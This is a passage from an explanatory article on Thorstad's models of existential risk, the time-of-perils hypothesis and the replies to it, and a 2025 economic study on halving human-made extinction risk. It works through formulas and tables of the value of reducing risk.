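At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. A 10% cut that lasted only ten centuries would still be worth 0.48v, because humanity is unlikely to survive longer than that anyway.

The gain grows without limit as f approaches 1, and eliminating all risk for ever would have infinite value in this model. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do that, and he doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, would still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

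### A time of perils

A high risk today is compatible with astronomical value if the risk later falls. Suppose it is r for N centuries, including this one, and ℓ in every century after that. Once humanity is safe, the future is worth (1 − ℓ)v/ℓ, which Thorstad calls V_SAFE. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_SAFE

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. In the second part, f × r is the chance that the reduction saves humanity this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of then surviving the remaining dangerous centuries to reach the safe future.

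The table shows the value of a 10% relative reduction when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last extends them to a later risk of one in a million.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |
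| 0.0001% | 16,000v | 8,192v | 2,684v | 288v | 0.5v |

(The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but that value belongs to 0.01%.)

A reduction in risk has a very high value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of a long life afterwards and has good reason to spend heavily on staying safe today. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

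If risk returned to natural levels, the reduction would be valuable, though less so than Bostrom's argument suggests. The highest estimate for mammals corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.018% per century. If two dangerous centuries were followed by that level of risk, a 10% reduction would be worth about 89v. A civilisation would have to be far safer than an ordinary species for the value to come close to Bostrom's figure.

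### Is a safe future likely?

*High risk, low reward* argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect such a fall in risk. People who think the risk is high today usually blame technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Without a further argument, their reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

One proposed reason why risk might fall is that humanity will become wiser. Carl Sagan and Ord both attribute the present danger to power growing faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will develop virtues such as patience and unity, as people do when they grow up. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He considers what would happen if all countries acted as one. The government of a country with 5% of the world's population would then care about the safety of 20 times as many people. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than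 sevenfold. Even if a twentyfold increase in concern reduced risk twentyfold, from 20% per century to 1%, this would achieve little, as the first row of the table shows.

Settlements in space might also make humanity safer, since people living elsewhere could survive an asteroid hitting the Earth. But Ord puts all natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all causes, so removing it would hardly change the total. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or from people determined to spread an engineered disease. The great distances between stars could eventually provide protection, but the time of perils would then last many thousands of years.

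He thinks one of the best arguments is the economic one that richer societies will spend more on safety, though he doubts that it applies to dangers from technology. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the risks, because he thinks it raises too many other questions for one paper. This is a significant gap, since some of his critics rely on that argument.

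Thorstad adds that later generations would have to cooperate to keep risk low. A single century with a 10% risk adds as much danger as 100,000 centuries at one in a million. Each generation would bear the full burden of its own precautions, while most of the benefit would go to people not yet born, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless. This is a strong objection to expecting safety that depends on constant effort, but a weaker one if safety comes from a lasting change in circumstances, such as independent settlements around many stars.

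In the thread *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant argued that the claim that risk will fall needs less support than Thorstad demands. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk used to be low. If it is now high, something surprising has already happened, and a later fall would be no more surprising than the risk staying high permanently. The participant compared this with dangers to individuals, such as an infectious disease or a gunshot, which tend to kill a person quickly or go away. Hardly anyone faces a one in four chance of death in period after period.

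Another participant replied that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk is only one of many ways risk might fall. The risk might instead rise and fall repeatedly, drift at random, or jump to a new level and stay there. The comparison with individuals may also mislead, because people who face a high risk for long don't survive to provide examples. The first participant conceded the point about repeated rises and falls, but still thought such reasoning could justify odds of no more than about a thousand to one against a time of perils. The same comparison also made the first participant doubt that the risk would fall far below its old natural level. The last row of the table therefore has little support from past experience.

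### Small chances of a very long future

People who aren't sure whether the risk will fall can still use the formula δ × A, by averaging A over the possibilities. The probabilities in this average must be conditional on humanity surviving this century. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the later risk will be 0.01% per century and a 99% chance that it will be 20%. The expected future is then

0.01 × 10,000v + 0.99 × 5v = 105v

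Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 1.05v, about 21 times as much as when the later risk is certain to be 20%. Almost all of that value comes from the 1% chance of safety. Mixtures of high and low hazards follow the same pattern, with the lowest hazard dominating in the long run.

Joe Benton used this reasoning in a comment on Thorstad's post. In Benton's example, humanity faces ten centuries with a 10% risk in each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. With Bostrom's billion people, the future contains about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ expected lives. Benton considered cutting this century's risk by one part in 100 million of itself and valued the cut at 1.4 million lives. The model's assumptions actually give

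10⁻⁸ × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 390,000 lives

Benton put at least a 5% probability on the model being reasonable, which leaves an expected gain of about 19,000 lives. This is still a large gain from such a small change, though it is far below Bostrom's hundred million, partly because the cut in risk is relative and so only a tenth as large in absolute terms.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a December 2025 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes a more general argument. Very long or very large futures dominate the average unless their probability falls at least as fast as their value rises. For example, a 1% chance of a later risk of 0.01% and a one in 10,000 chance of a later risk of one in a million each add about 100v to the expected future. The essay argues that nobody can be confident that the probabilities fall that fast. It starts from an estimate of 10³⁰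 future people, gives it a 1% chance of being right, and divides the value by a further 10,000 to allow for Thorstad's objections. Lowering the risk by one in a billion would still be worth 10¹⁵ lives.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result now depends on the 1%. In the comments on his post, Thorstad warned that choosing a probability isn't an argument for it, and that some supporters of reducing existential risk are too quick to assign probabilities to models without defending them. The essay's method also lets very small chances of enormous benefits decide what to do, which many philosophers consider a mistake. The essay even suggests that the expected value of the future is infinite. If so, every action that leaves humanity some chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, and the calculation no longer helps anyone choose between those actions.

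The case for reducing risk is much stronger if it doesn't depend on very small probabilities. Ord puts the chance of lasting safety at more than one half, and Benton puts it at at least a few per cent. The sceptics' best reply is that such estimates need justification.

### Halving human-made risk for a century

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a study in the journal *Risks*, estimates the benefit of halving all extinction risk from human activity between 2026 and 2125. Its model assumes that this risk has a constant yearly probability R, except during the century when people halve it. The model covers 1.6 million years, which would bring our species' total lifespan to that of *Homo erectus*. In the main version, the population stays constant and a future year of life counts as much as a present one.

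The study converts published estimates into yearly risks, again assuming a constant rate. These range from 0.07%, based on Leslie's estimate, to 1.5%, based on a scenario exercise about extinction by 2080. Within this range, halving the risk for a century adds 35.24 to 49.08 years to humanity's expected survival. With 8.4 billion people, that is 296 to 412 billion years of life.

The gain changes little, even though the yearly risk varies by a factor of 20. The Simple Model explains why: halving one century's risk is worth half a century, whatever the risk. In continuous time, the exact gain in expected survival is

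(1 − exp(−50R)) / R

which gives 49 years at the lowest risk and 35 at the highest. It approaches 50 years as the risk falls, but can never exceed it. The gain is smaller at high risks because humanity may not last long enough to benefit from the whole century of greater safety.

The study converts the benefit into money by valuing each year of life at average world income. It reports two conflicting ranges, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion. Multiplying its life-years by its figure for income per person, $13,138, gives about $3,900 to $5,400 trillion, which is closer to the second range. The study doesn't estimate what halving the risk would cost or identify policies that would do it.

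It also tests several of its assumptions:

- **Time horizon.** Shortening the horizon from 1.6 million years to 370,000, 50,000 or 10,000 hardly changes the number of years gained, a result that surprised the researchers. At the risks that the experts suggest, humanity rarely lasts beyond 10,000 years in the model, so the extra time makes little difference.
- **Effort.** The gain depends strongly on whether people reduce the risk by 25%, 50% or 75%. By the Simple Model, these should be worth up to about 25, 50 and 75 years.
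- **Duration.** Efforts that last 200 or 400 years bring larger benefits than those that last 50 or 100.
- **Growth.** Population or income growth of only 0.001% a year greatly increases the benefit at some levels of risk. At ordinary growth rates, the totals become too large to use.
- **Discounting.** A discount rate above 0.0001% a year makes the benefit negative at some levels of risk.

Halving the risk can only help humanity survive longer, so a negative benefit is a sign of a problem with the method, which the study partly acknowledges. All of its averages are conditional on humanity dying out within the time horizon, so they leave out the futures in which it survives to the end. This omission is harmless when the risk is high, because there are hardly any such futures, but when the risk is very low it excludes nearly all futures. As R approaches zero, the study's formula still gives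 a benefit of about 25 extra years for halving a risk that has almost disappeared.

The same problem may explain why the study finds larger benefits when natural risk is higher. In an ordinary average, a higher natural risk shortens the future that people are protecting, which makes the reduction less valuable. These difficulties do not affect the figures of 35 to 49 years, because the risks behind them are high enough that the omitted futures do not matter.

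Those figures depend on the risk returning to its old level in 2126 and staying there, and the study suggests later work should let it vary. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, halving it for a century adds about 48 years to humanity's expected survival. If the risk instead fell to 0.001% a year after that century, with or without the earlier halving, the same reduction would add about 8,600 years.
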